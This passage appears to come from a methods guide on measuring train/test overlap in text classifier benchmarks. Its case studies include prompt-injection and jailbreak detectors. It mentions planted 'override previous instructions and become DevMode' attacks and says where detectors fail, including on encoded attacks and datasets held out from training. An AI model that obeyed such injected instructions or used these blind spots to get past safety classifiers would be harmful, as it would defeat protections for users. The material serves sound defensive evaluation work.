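On the first two datasets, a few lines of code did about as well as a neural network. Part of the reason may be that BERT learned mostly from English text and was weak in Kinyarwanda and Kirundi. A narrow gap can come from a poor classifier as well as an easy test. On Ohsumed the gap was over 35 points, so BERT had learned to do more there than copy the label of the most similar abstract.

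A classifier that beats the single-neighbour matcher may still rely on word counts, so an evaluator should also run a stronger word-count baseline. Opitz trained a linear classifier on weighted word counts, and it averaged 87.8% over seven datasets, against 88.1% for BERT and 76.5% for the matcher. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares word-count safety filters with much larger neural ones, including on prompts from sources absent from the training data.

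Opitz found that ties can distort the baseline's score. When the word matcher uses two neighbours, they often have different labels. The paper he was re-examining, which classified texts by how well they compress together, counted a tie as correct if either label was right. That rule raised the matcher's average from 74.4% to 83.5%. One neighbour is better for finding copies, because using two can hide them even when ties are broken fairly. On the Filipino dataset, where test and training data appeared identical, the matcher scored 99.7% with one neighbour but 88.5% with two, since the second neighbour sometimes had a different label and the tie was broken at random.

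### A purchasing dataset in which most test rows were repeats

The most thorough recent example is from purchasing, where large organisations assign every purchase a product code based on a short description such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) assembled about 1.26 million coded purchases made by two US state governments. California's descriptions are terse and fall under 13,399 codes, while Washington's are full product titles from an Amazon marketplace, with 2,629 codes at the most detailed level.

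Organisations buy the same things repeatedly. When Gupta split the rows at random, 60.7% of the California test rows and 61.2% of the Washington test rows had descriptions that also appeared in the training data, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. Counting only exact matches, the shares were still 54.7% and 60.6%.

He then scored several classifiers separately on repeated ("seen") and new ("novel") descriptions. One used *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. DistilBERT, a compact neural model, also appeared in Verma's study of fake news.

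| Classifier | California, seen | California, novel | Washington, seen | Washington, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes on words | 56.0% | 31.9% | 84.9% | 69.4% |
| nearest neighbour on words | 53.0% | 29.2% | 95.9% | 73.9% |
| nearest neighbour on embeddings | 53.9% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 76.6% |
| DistilBERT | 54.0% | 29.6% | 92.5% | 78.5% |

Naive Bayes scored 45.9% overall in California, which describes neither its performance on repeats nor its performance on new items. Embeddings narrowed the gap for nearest-neighbour matching from 23.8 points to 19.1, so comparing meanings instead of words helped somewhat. (A later section takes up embeddings as a remedy.)

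It may seem odd that classifiers got barely half of the repeated descriptions right. One reason is that California's buyers often gave the same description different codes. If a description occurs ten times, six under one code and four under another, a classifier that sees only the text can get at most six right. Adding up the most common code for every description gives the highest possible accuracy:

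$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\max_{c} n(t,c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of rows and $n(t,c)$ is the number of times text $t$ has code $c$. Gupta found a ceiling of 79.4% for California and 98.4% for Washington. Computing the ceiling takes little extra work after a search for duplicates, and it prevents a false alarm when a classifier fails on texts it has seen.

#### How the split changed the ranking

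Gupta compared the random split with three others. One kept all rows with the same description on the same side, one tested on later periods, and one tested on suppliers absent from the training data. The results for Washington were:

| Split | Test rows with seen text | Nearest neighbour on words | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 61% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| grouped by description | 0% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
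| later periods | 27% | 81.3% | 84.9% |
| new suppliers | 42% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

On the random split, the nearest-neighbour program and the neural network were statistically tied, so that result gave no reason to choose the network. On the other three splits, the network led by 2.3 to 3.6 points. Gupta calls all three leak-free, but only the grouped split removes every repeated description. The other two keep the repeats that would occur naturally.

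The ranking didn't change in California, where naive Bayes came first on all four splits, but DistilBERT's lead over the nearest-neighbour program grew from 0.7 points on the random split to 5.9 on the grouped one. Each network was trained only once per split, so some of these margins could shift with another training run.

No single correction turns a random-split score into a fair one, because the drop differs between programs. In California, moving from the random to the grouped split lowered the nearest-neighbour program's score by 8.6 points, naive Bayes's by 5.1 and DistilBERT's by 3.4. The programs that rely most on stored examples lose the most, as one would expect.

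#### When matching repeats is useful

Gupta argues that repeated items distort a measurement but help a working product. If a customer has already coded an item, looking up the old code takes less work and is more reliable than predicting a new one. His company's product, SpendSide, looks up existing codes first and uses a trained model only for the remaining items. Across three pilot organisations with 920,927 purchase lines, the share of lines with a code rose from about half to between 98.3% and 99.3%, mostly because of records the organisations already had.

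An overlap matcher can be the right tool when deployed inputs repeat and nobody is trying to evade it. A fraud filter doesn't meet these conditions, because fraudsters can reword their messages once the old ones stop working.

The product also allowed a rough check of the benchmark. In one month, human reviewers accepted 351 (32.4%) of the 1,084 suggestions that the model made for items with no earlier match. Naive Bayes and the embedding matcher scored similarly on California's novel descriptions, at 31.9% and 34.8%. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the organisations used different product categories from the benchmark's, their individual acceptance rates varied by about nine points, and accepting a suggestion isn't the same as matching a recorded code. Gupta also discloses that he founded the company that develops SpendSide and that nobody independent checked the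 pilot figures. Others can re-run the benchmark, which uses public data.

### Unfamiliar inputs may also be harder

Gupta's results show that memorisation explains only part of the drop in accuracy from high-similarity to low-similarity inputs. Naive Bayes scored 31.9% on novel descriptions in the random split but 40.8% on the grouped split, where every description was novel. Gupta attributes the difference to near-duplicates and shared brand names that grouping does not remove, and to a more varied training set.

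Rarity probably contributes too. If a random split puts 80% of rows in the training set, a test row whose description occurs five times has only a $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, chance that the other four copies are also in the test set. The "novel" rows are therefore almost all one-off purchases, which may be inherently harder to code. A grouped split also puts some common items in the test set.

One way to separate the two effects is to test a second classifier, not trained on that data, on the same bands. If its accuracy falls just as much, the low-similarity inputs are simply harder.

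Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) supply the figures for such a comparison in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. They built a detector of harmful requests that reads a language model's internal activity, trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes requests disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The two collections share a source of chat logs. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) found identical prompts in the development data of one and the test data of the other, and also reported its averages without that pairing.

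To test how much similarity to the training set mattered, Mohammad and Bayazıt selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared few two-word sequences with that set and used attack strategies absent from it. They also scored two published safety classifiers, ShieldGemma-2 and Llama Guard 3, which they say had no overlap with WildGuardMix.

| Detector | Trained on WildGuardMix | F1, all prompts | F1, 412 low-overlap prompts | Drop |
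|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector | yes | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| linear classifier on embeddings | yes | 94.2 | 90.1 | 4.1 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | no | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | no | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.6 |

The new detector and ShieldGemma-2 lost exactly the same amount, so most of the new detector's drop, and perhaps all of it, could be due to harder prompts rather than unfamiliar wording. The linear classifier lost more than either outside model, so it may have relied more on word overlap, but with 412 prompts, a one-point difference reflects only a handful of cases. The paper reports that its detector keeps a lead of about 2.5 to 3 points over the safety classifiers on these prompts, but its own scores show leads of 0.9 and 1.5 points.

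The selection also combined low word overlap with a new attack strategy, so their effects can't be separated. Testing the effect of wording alone would require varying overlap while keeping the strategy fixed.

### How a low similarity can mislead

The methods above are unreliable when a short part of a long text determines its label, because a low similarity score then doesn't mean the test input is new.

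In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document, hoping that an AI assistant will read and obey them. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, used a language model to generate training and test documents for a detector of such attacks. Rai compared each of the 311 malicious test documents with the training documents containing the same type of attack, using the Jaccard similarity of their four-word runs. Similarity to the closest training document averaged 0.06 and was at most 0.39, below Rai's cut-off of 0.5 for near-duplicates.

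Yet the same attack templates appeared on both sides of the split. In the most similar pair, both documents contained an instruction for the assistant to override its previous instructions and become "DevMode". The instruction was inside the abstract of a research paper in one document and inside a list of symptoms in the other. Rai acknowledges this and notes that the surrounding text varies more than the attacks do.

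Even a Jaccard similarity of 0.39 is higher than it sounds. Two texts with the same number of four-word runs share 56% of them at that score, and a cut-off of 0.5 lets through any such pair that shares less than two thirds.

Longer surrounding text, or *carrier text*, dilutes the similarity much further. Take two documents of 210 distinct tokens each. Both contain the same 10-token attack, and their other 200 tokens are entirely different:

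$$J = \frac{10}{10 + 200 + 200} = \frac{10}{410} \approx 0.02$$

By this measure the documents are almost unrelated, even though they contain the same attack. Comparing four-word runs doesn't help, because the attack contributes only 7 of the 407 distinct runs. The overlap coefficient is also low, at 10/210, or about 0.05.

Worse, the search for the nearest training example may return the wrong document. Two 210-token articles about the same disease might share 50 tokens but contain different attacks, giving a similarity of 50/370, or 0.14. The evaluator would then see an unrelated attack in the closest match and conclude that the test attack was new.

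A difference in length has a similar effect. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), which isn't about classifiers, compares 110 test questions with 220-token chunks of video subtitles. It concludes from low overlap, including low Jaccard similarity, that the text wasn't directly reused. But Jaccard similarity can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by that of the larger. A question with 15 distinct tokens that appears word for word in a chunk with 120 distinct tokens scores 0.125. The study also compares the test questions with 174 training questions, which is more informative because both sets are questions.

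Inputs with several parts need a separate measurement for each part. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examines a dataset where each item is two sentences and a condition under which to compare them. Only 0.042% of the test items had an exact copy in the training set, but 27% of the test sentences and 41% of the test conditions also appeared there.

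The remedy is to compare only the *label-bearing spans*, the parts of the texts that determine their labels. In the example above, comparing only the two attacks gives a similarity of 1. When a program generates the data by inserting attacks into documents, it can record where each attack begins and ends. In other datasets, people have to mark the spans, at least in a sample. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can split every text into overlapping windows of, say, ten tokens and, for each test text, keep the highest similarity between any of its windows and any training window. Stock phrases will produce some matches by chance, so the evaluator should run harmless test texts through the same procedure for comparison.

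The baseline matcher should work on spans too. Rai's simplest baseline, a list of hand-written search patterns, caught 68.8% of the attacks, while his trained detector caught 99.4%. He takes the weak result as evidence that the data is not trivially easy. But such a list finds only the phrases its author thought of. A matcher that stored the attacks from the training set and looked for them in each new document would be a much tougher comparison.

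## Splitting the data so that near-copies do not fall on both sides

If many test inputs turn out to be near-copies of training examples, the evaluator can divide the data again so that copies stay together. The main options, from loosest to strictest, are:

| Split | What it keeps out of the test set | What can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| random | nothing | exact copies, near-copies, shared templates |
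| exact duplicates removed | texts identical to a training text | copies with a single changed word |
| near-duplicates removed at a Jaccard threshold | copies with few changed words | reworded copies, short shared passages in long texts |
| grouped by source sentence or template | everything known to come from a training source | unrecorded sources, shared authors, house style |
| whole datasets held out | the habits of one dataset's makers | texts that two datasets both took from elsewhere |

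### What a random split lets through

A random split assigns each text separately. If 80% of the texts go into training and a test message has one copy elsewhere in the data, that copy has an 80% chance of being in the training set.

*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 262,276 Reddit records about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts. About 149,000 were original posts. The other 113,000 were altered versions of posts, produced by *augmentation*, a common way of enlarging a dataset. After a random split, a search for near-duplicates flagged 29.1% of the test records. Tracing the altered records back to their originals showed that 50.2% of test records were linked to a training record, meaning that both came from the same original post. Of the test records that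 the search had not flagged, 30.0% were linked in this way. Together these figures imply that the search found only about 58% of the linked records.

Leaks like this can raise scores a lot. Boulila and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hammad and Rababah, also on mental-health posts, which cut posts into segments and duplicated examples of rare classes before splitting the data into training and test sets. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the classes, was about 0.96. It fell to 0.67 when Hammad and Rababah split the data by original post and duplicated only training examples.

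### Removing exact and near-duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to remove after standardising case, punctuation and spacing. Gupta achieved the same effect by grouping identical purchase descriptions, and also scored a baseline that always predicts the most common code. The baseline's score barely changed, as expected, because it ignores the text and so can't benefit from duplicates. If its score does change a lot, the new split has probably also changed the mix of classes.

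Near-duplicate removal also drops any test input whose Jaccard similarity to a training text reaches a threshold such as 0.8. For very large collections, comparing every pair takes too long, so developers usually estimate the similarities with *MinHash*.

A program can estimate the Jaccard similarity of two texts by shuffling the whole vocabulary many times. After each shuffle, it finds which of each text's words comes first in the new order, and it counts how often the two texts have the same first word. In practice, hash functions imitate the shuffles. The two payment messages from the first section ("please wire the payment to this account today" and "please send the payment to my account") contain 10 distinct words between them and share 5. Each of the 10 is equally likely to come first, and the messages have the same first word exactly when it is one of the shared 5. The chance of a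 match is therefore 5/10, which is their Jaccard similarity. With 400 shuffles, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.025.

Each text now has a short list of first words in place of its full word set. To avoid comparing every pair of lists, the program can split each list into bands and compare only texts whose lists match on at least one whole band, a technique called *locality-sensitive hashing*. With 20 bands of 5 words, the program will almost certainly compare two texts with a similarity of 0.8, but has about a 5% chance of comparing two with a similarity of 0.3.

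### Why a Jaccard threshold misses reworded copies

MinHash estimates the same quantity an overlap matcher computes, so both miss the same pairs. The reworded invoice fraud message from the section on marker deletion had a similarity of 0.08 to the stored message. If the stored message is in the training set and the reworded one is in the test set, a deduplication threshold of 0.8 leaves both in place. Measuring each test message's similarity to its nearest training message afterwards won't reveal the problem either, because it uses the same formula.

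How much this matters depends on the classifier. Paraphrases that an overlap matcher can't recognise don't raise its test score, but copies with a similarity between its threshold and the cleaning threshold do. For example, replacing two words of a 13-word message lowers its similarity to the original to 11/15, or 0.73. The copy survives cleaning at 0.8, and a matcher with a threshold of 0.5 still flags it.

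Full paraphrases of training examples in the test set can also inflate the score of a classifier that compares meanings. It may recognise a reworded training request but be unable to judge a new kind of request. Similarly, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that language models trained on rephrased questions from three widely used benchmarks matched GPT-4's scores on those benchmarks.

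In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many reworded copies the usual filters catch. Their test items were problems for language models to solve, not texts for classifiers to label. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates* of problems from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP. A training item counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task in another form, posed a more general task, or supplied the key idea. They shortlisted training items whose embeddings were similar to those of the benchmark problems, and another language model then judged each pair.

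They then ran standard filters on the confirmed pairs. MinHash with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a check on how many 13-word runs of one text occur in the other, removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.00% of the MBPP pairs. The best single filter, which looks for a shared run of 50 characters, removed 6.52% and 0.27%. All the filters together removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

The rates would probably be higher for paraphrased emails, because the definition of a duplicate is broad and some pairs match a task described in English with a piece of code. Olmo 3's developers had also already filtered their data, which may have removed many of the easy copies. But the result means an evaluator shouldn't take a clean MinHash report as evidence that a dataset contains no reworded copies.

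Searching by embeddings finds more near-copies, but the matches need a second check. Spiesberger and colleagues found that even among pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

A Jaccard filter can also delete test inputs that the evaluator needs. "Please do not wire the payment to this account today" has a similarity of 0.80 to the stored fraud message but the opposite label. Cleaning at 0.8 would delete it, even though messages like this expose an overlap matcher. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* describes a related false alarm, in which a filter matched two different multiple-choice questions because their answer options looked alike. Flagged pairs with different labels are therefore worth reading before deleting anything, and those that really differ in meaning are worth keeping as a separate test.

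### Grouping by source

A *grouped split* keeps all examples from one source on the same side, however little they resemble each other. The source might be a sentence that somebody paraphrased, an original post, or a template that a program filled in. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship identification in Romanian texts, assigns each source text to training, validation or test before cutting it into fragments, so all fragments of a text stay on the same side. The same order works for paraphrasing, augmentation and filling in templates.

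Boulila and colleagues split their Reddit data this way and used only original posts for validation and testing. The share of test posts with a near-duplicate in training fell from 29.1% to 0.4%, though 0.8% of test posts still had a very close match in training by embeddings. They could not check whether posts by the same author or from the same discussion thread fell on both sides of the split.

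#### Why the groups have to come from records

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes two ways grouping can go wrong. Bayizere was building a classifier to judge how urgently patients need care, based on messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program made the dataset by surrounding each symptom phrase with varying greetings, times and closing lines, and the symptom phrase alone determined the label.

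An early version of the dataset had a million rows and a test set that held out whole "families" of examples, so no family was in both training and test. None of the 114,321 test rows appeared word for word in training, but every one contained a symptom phrase that did. This was recorded from the start in the file describing the split, but Bayizere had looked only at the counts of shared rows and shared families, which were both zero.

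A near-duplicate filter would probably also have missed much of this. Two of the rows Bayizere prints from a later version contain the same complaint of fever and a rash all over the body. They share 10 of 17 distinct words, a similarity of 0.59, which is well below the usual thresholds.

The later version held out phrases, but many symptoms had two phrasings, one for a patient and one for a relative describing the patient. The two phrasings for the fever and rash had a Jaccard similarity of 0.40, below the near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. Bayizere first grouped phrases when one contained the other. By his count, which he can no longer reproduce, this put the two phrasings in different groups for 60 of the 61 symptoms that had both. He solved the problem by using the authoring records, which listed the phrases written for each symptom. He couldn't have done this with only a plain list of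 phrases, so dataset makers should publish a source identifier with every example.

Grouping the data properly also shows how little of it is independent. Bayizere's final evaluation set had 17,942 rows made from nine sentences, which formed five groups. Four of the sentences were critical cases, so a classifier that consistently misread one of them would lose about 25 points of recall on that class. The set is closer to nine observations than to 17,942, a problem covered in the section on scoring.

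#### When everything is in one group

Some datasets have several kinds of source at once. For *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built a set of prompts for training detectors of hidden instructions. Most of the prompts combine one of 12 task templates with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction. On a random split, the detector scored 100%, and 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

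If an evaluator groups prompts that share a template or a document, the whole dataset soon becomes a single group, because each template appears with many documents and each document with many templates. The evaluator then has to reserve some templates, documents and instructions for the test and discard prompts that mix reserved and unreserved parts. If this discards too much data, the evaluator can reserve only the parts that determine the label, which for these prompts are the inserted instructions.

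### Holding out whole datasets

Even a perfect grouped split leaves in place the patterns that all examples in a dataset share. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and just as much on the other half, whose problems had no copies in the added data. Accuracy didn't improve on a second benchmark of detective puzzles. This is weak evidence that the gain doesn't transfer, because the model scored near chance on the puzzles throughout, and reworded copies barely helped on a third benchmark of logic problems. Still, the MuSR result suggests that a model can learn how a dataset's items work in general, which no grouping within the dataset would prevent.

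*Leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation deals with this by training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until each dataset has been left out once. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to detecting malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts included requests for harmful content, attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and ordinary harmless text. The detector was a linear classifier that took as input the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processed each prompt.

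Fomin measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets and tests on each fifth of the data in turn, the AUC was 0.996. When whole datasets were held out, it fell to 0.912. The detector therefore ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly, up from 0.4%. Detectors built on three other language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points of AUC.

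Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without training data from the same source:

| Dataset | Same source in training | Dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (jailbreaks, role-playing) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
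| enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (overridden instructions, political bias) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use somewhat different samples, so small differences between them mean little, but the large ones would matter in practice. For example, a detector trained without the Enron emails flagged about 17% of them as malicious, although all are harmless.

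One reason for the gap is that 11 of the datasets each contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising their source, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But the five datasets with a more even mixture of classes still had an average gap of 12.5 points, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap.

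#### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin also looked at what the classifiers relied on. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a language model's activity as a long list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out and calculated how much of each feature's weight survived in the worst case:

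$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all datasets present, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. Fomin called a feature dataset-dependent if $r_j$ was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were dataset-dependent for Llama and 44% for Gemma-3-27B, a larger model. These percentages depend on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

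Deleting the 14 such features found for Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

#### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies and measured how each changed overall performance on held-out datasets. The last one used Gemma and the rest used Llama:

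| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| train the network to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| remove the 16 directions of activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| the same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| set dataset-dependent features to zero | +0.7 |

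Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset was the most informative failure. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference (−0.02 points), so the dataset directions must also help to identify malicious prompts. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34 on a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs. Fomin didn't tune every method exhaustively, so better settings may exist. But an evaluator should repeat the held-out test before assuming that a standard correction has solved the problem.

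A held-out dataset can still contain texts that are also in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When one of those datasets is held out, the copies in the others remain in training. This would make the held-out scores slightly too high, so the true gap is probably a little larger. Evaluators should remove duplicates across datasets before holding any out.

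### Other reasons for a drop on a held-out dataset

A new dataset usually differs in topic, style, class proportions and label definitions, as well as in wording. Any of these differences could cause a drop in accuracy, so a drop doesn't prove that the classifier was matching words.

When Fomin held out the InjecAgent dataset, the detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the one built on a small Qwen model caught none. Word overlap between the training and test data can't explain this difference, because both detectors were trained on the same prompts. The difference must come from how the two language models represent the prompts, or from where the detectors' thresholds fell.

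Thresholds are a problem for this kind of test. Fomin used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to measure accuracy, but the best cut-off varied widely across held-out datasets. A detector can rank prompts well and still have poor accuracy because its scores have all shifted up or down. The overall AUC has a similar weakness because it pools scores from separately trained classifiers.

The share of each class can also differ widely between datasets. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which holds out whole datasets of facial expressions, reports that one facial movement occurs in 65% of the images in one dataset and about 1% in another. Some measures, including F1, depend heavily on these shares, so scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

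Akhi's stricter split shows that unfamiliar types of content, rather than new wording, can cause most of a drop in accuracy. The test used new documents, new attack instructions and new harmless instructions, and accuracy fell from 100% to 75.5%. However, the split also left three types of attack out of training, including instructions disguised by encoding. The detector caught every attack of the two types hidden in or after documents, although their wording was new, but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks. Adding 24 training examples of two missing types raised accuracy on a relevant part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

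Evaluators need tests that change less to find out how much of a drop is due to wording. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, used one dataset at a time and kept its labels. They identified the phrases most typical of each class and linked each phrase to every document containing it. They then put the largest connected cluster of documents in the training set and the others in the test set, so the two sets shared none of those phrases. Among robotics papers, for example, "motion planning" occurred only in the training set and "multi robot" only in the test set.

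A neural network classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 91.4% accuracy on a random split and 83.1% on this one. Accuracy at identifying the subject of scientific abstracts fell from 67.8% to 46.5%. These drops are better evidence that a classifier relies on particular words than a drop on a new dataset would be, but the training and test texts differ in more than wording. Papers on motion planning and papers on teams of robots cover different topics, and the phrases are good evidence of a paper's subject.

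With enough data, an evaluator can vary each factor separately. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) does this for detectors of machine-written text, with separate tests for a new prompt, a new language model and a new dataset. For a fraud filter, one test could use the same kinds of fraud at a different company, and another could use new kinds of fraud at the same company.

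If only one outside dataset is available, the similarity bands from the previous section can help explain a drop in accuracy. If the classifier loses as much accuracy on inputs that closely resemble training examples as on other inputs, unfamiliar wording is probably not the main cause. It also helps to have someone relabel a sample of the new dataset using the training set's definition of the class. If they disagree with 10% of the published labels, even a classifier that applies that definition perfectly would score only 90%.

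## Building a paraphrase test

A *paraphrase test* consists of reworded versions of known examples. It checks for word matching more directly than a held-out dataset does, because the topics and class proportions stay the same. Building one takes six steps:

1. Choose examples of every class from outside the training data.
2. Have people or language models reword them.
3. Set aside any rewording that still shares many words with a training example.
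4. Have somebody who didn't write the paraphrases label them without seeing the originals.
5. Treat negative examples, such as genuine payment requests, in the same way as positive ones.
6. Fix the test set before looking at any scores on it.

The evaluator then scores the classifier on both the originals and the paraphrases. Without the originals, a low score on the paraphrases could just mean that the chosen examples were hard.

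### Choosing examples and checking overlap

The originals should come from the held-out side of a grouped split. Training on them would raise the classifier's score on the originals and exaggerate the drop from originals to paraphrases. It might also raise the score on some of the paraphrases.

The evaluator has to compare each paraphrase with every training example, not just with its original, because a paraphrase that shares few words with its original can still share many with another example. The reworded invoice message from earlier ("Kindly wire what you owe us into the replacement account before this evening") has a similarity of 0.08 to its original. But suppose the training set also contains the fraudulent message "Kindly wire what you owe into the account below before Friday". The two share 9 of 15 distinct tokens, a similarity of 0.60, so an overlap matcher with a threshold of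 0.5 flags the paraphrase.

For short messages, a maximum similarity of 0.2 is a reasonable starting point. At that level, two 13-word messages share at most four words, some of which will be words like "the" and "to". If the training set is very large, however, even an unrelated message may be more similar than that to some training message. Running unrelated texts of the same length through the search shows how low the cut-off can go before it rejects almost everything.

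Rewordings above the cut-off are still useful. *MahaParaphrase* (2025) sorts its Marathi sentence pairs into five bands of Jaccard similarity, from 0–20% to 80–100%. An evaluator can group paraphrases the same way and score the classifier on each band as on an ordinary test set.

The evaluator should also count how many examples of each type remain after the cut-off. It is hard to reword a request for gift cards without saying "gift card", so a strict cut-off could remove most frauds of that kind. The test would then cover only the frauds that are easy to reword.

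### A formula for surface difference

Besides ignoring word order, Jaccard similarity treats "transfer" and "transferred" as unrelated words. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, combined it with two other measures. They were studying whether tests can still detect that a language model trained on a particular text if the developer paraphrased the text first. Their paraphrasing program, SAGE, scores the surface similarity of an original $x$ and a paraphrase $y$ as

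$$\text{WordSim}(x,y) = \frac{J(x,y) + T(x,y) + C(x,y)}{3}$$

Here $J$ is the Jaccard similarity of their words, $T$ is the share of three-word runs in $x$ that also occur in $y$, and $C$ is the same share for runs of five characters. Lower values mean a bigger change in wording. Here are two rewordings of "please wire the payment to this account today", with spaces counted as characters:

| Rewording | $J$ | $T$ | $C$ | WordSim |
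|---|---|---|---|---|
| to this account please wire the payment today | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| before tonight, move what we owe into the bank details below | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The first rewording changes only the word order. An overlap matcher would give the same result as before, but a classifier that uses word sequences might not. The evaluator should therefore report the three parts as well as the average, since each part suits a different kind of classifier.

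Swapping $x$ and $y$ can change the result, because $T$ and $C$ divide by the number of runs in $x$ only. When comparing a test input with training examples, it makes sense to use the test input as $x$. The two shares then measure how much of the test input's phrasing appears in the training text, even if the training text is much longer.

Ertan and colleagues had a language model write three versions of each passage and kept the one with the best balance of preserved meaning and low WordSim. They measured meaning by comparing the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the original and in the rewritten version. An evaluator could choose between candidates in a similar way, but should compute WordSim against every training example, not just the original, and use the highest value. A high meaning score doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

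### Checking that the meaning and label survived

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, reword each of 200 questions twice, with instructions to preserve every number, name and correct answer. They then checked the numbers in all 400 paraphrases against those in the originals.

Thirteen paraphrases (3.25%) had different numbers from the originals, but Singh and colleagues judged the quantities equivalent. For example, "a decade" had become 10 years. Some rewordings, though, did part of the arithmetic. One question mentioned five pen pals and said the writer had stopped writing to two of them, which the paraphrase shortened to "the remaining 3".

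The audit found two bigger problems. Six paraphrases, all of the longest type of question, stopped mid-sentence, and 138 of the 200 questions got the same rewording twice. Counting the duplicates as separate paraphrases would overstate the size of the test. Checking numbers also can't catch every change of meaning, since a paraphrase can keep an amount but reverse who owes it to whom.

Some changes of meaning don't matter for a classifier. Wahle (2025) notes in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are roughly equivalent in many settings, although "dog" is less specific. Losing this kind of detail can be harmless in one fraud message but change the label of another, as losing "new" did in the invoice message.

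The person who checks the label should see only the edited text, as in a marker-deletion test, because somebody who has read the original invoice message knows that the account was new and may not notice if a paraphrase leaves this out. Mixing some unedited originals into the batch provides a control. If checkers disagree with the recorded label on 8% of the originals and 9% of the paraphrases, the rewording has made few labels wrong. A second person can then compare each paraphrase with its original, because a paraphrase may keep the label "fraud" but describe a different fraud.

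#### Language models as judges

Checking paraphrases by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model to filter them. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning*, a study of *guard models*, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's messages for harmful content. They used the language model Qwen 1.5 4B to write the paraphrases and then to judge whether each one had the same meaning as its original.

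The judge was tested on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When pairs rated at least 4 out of 5 were counted as equivalent, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent, and it accepted only 57% of all the equivalent pairs.

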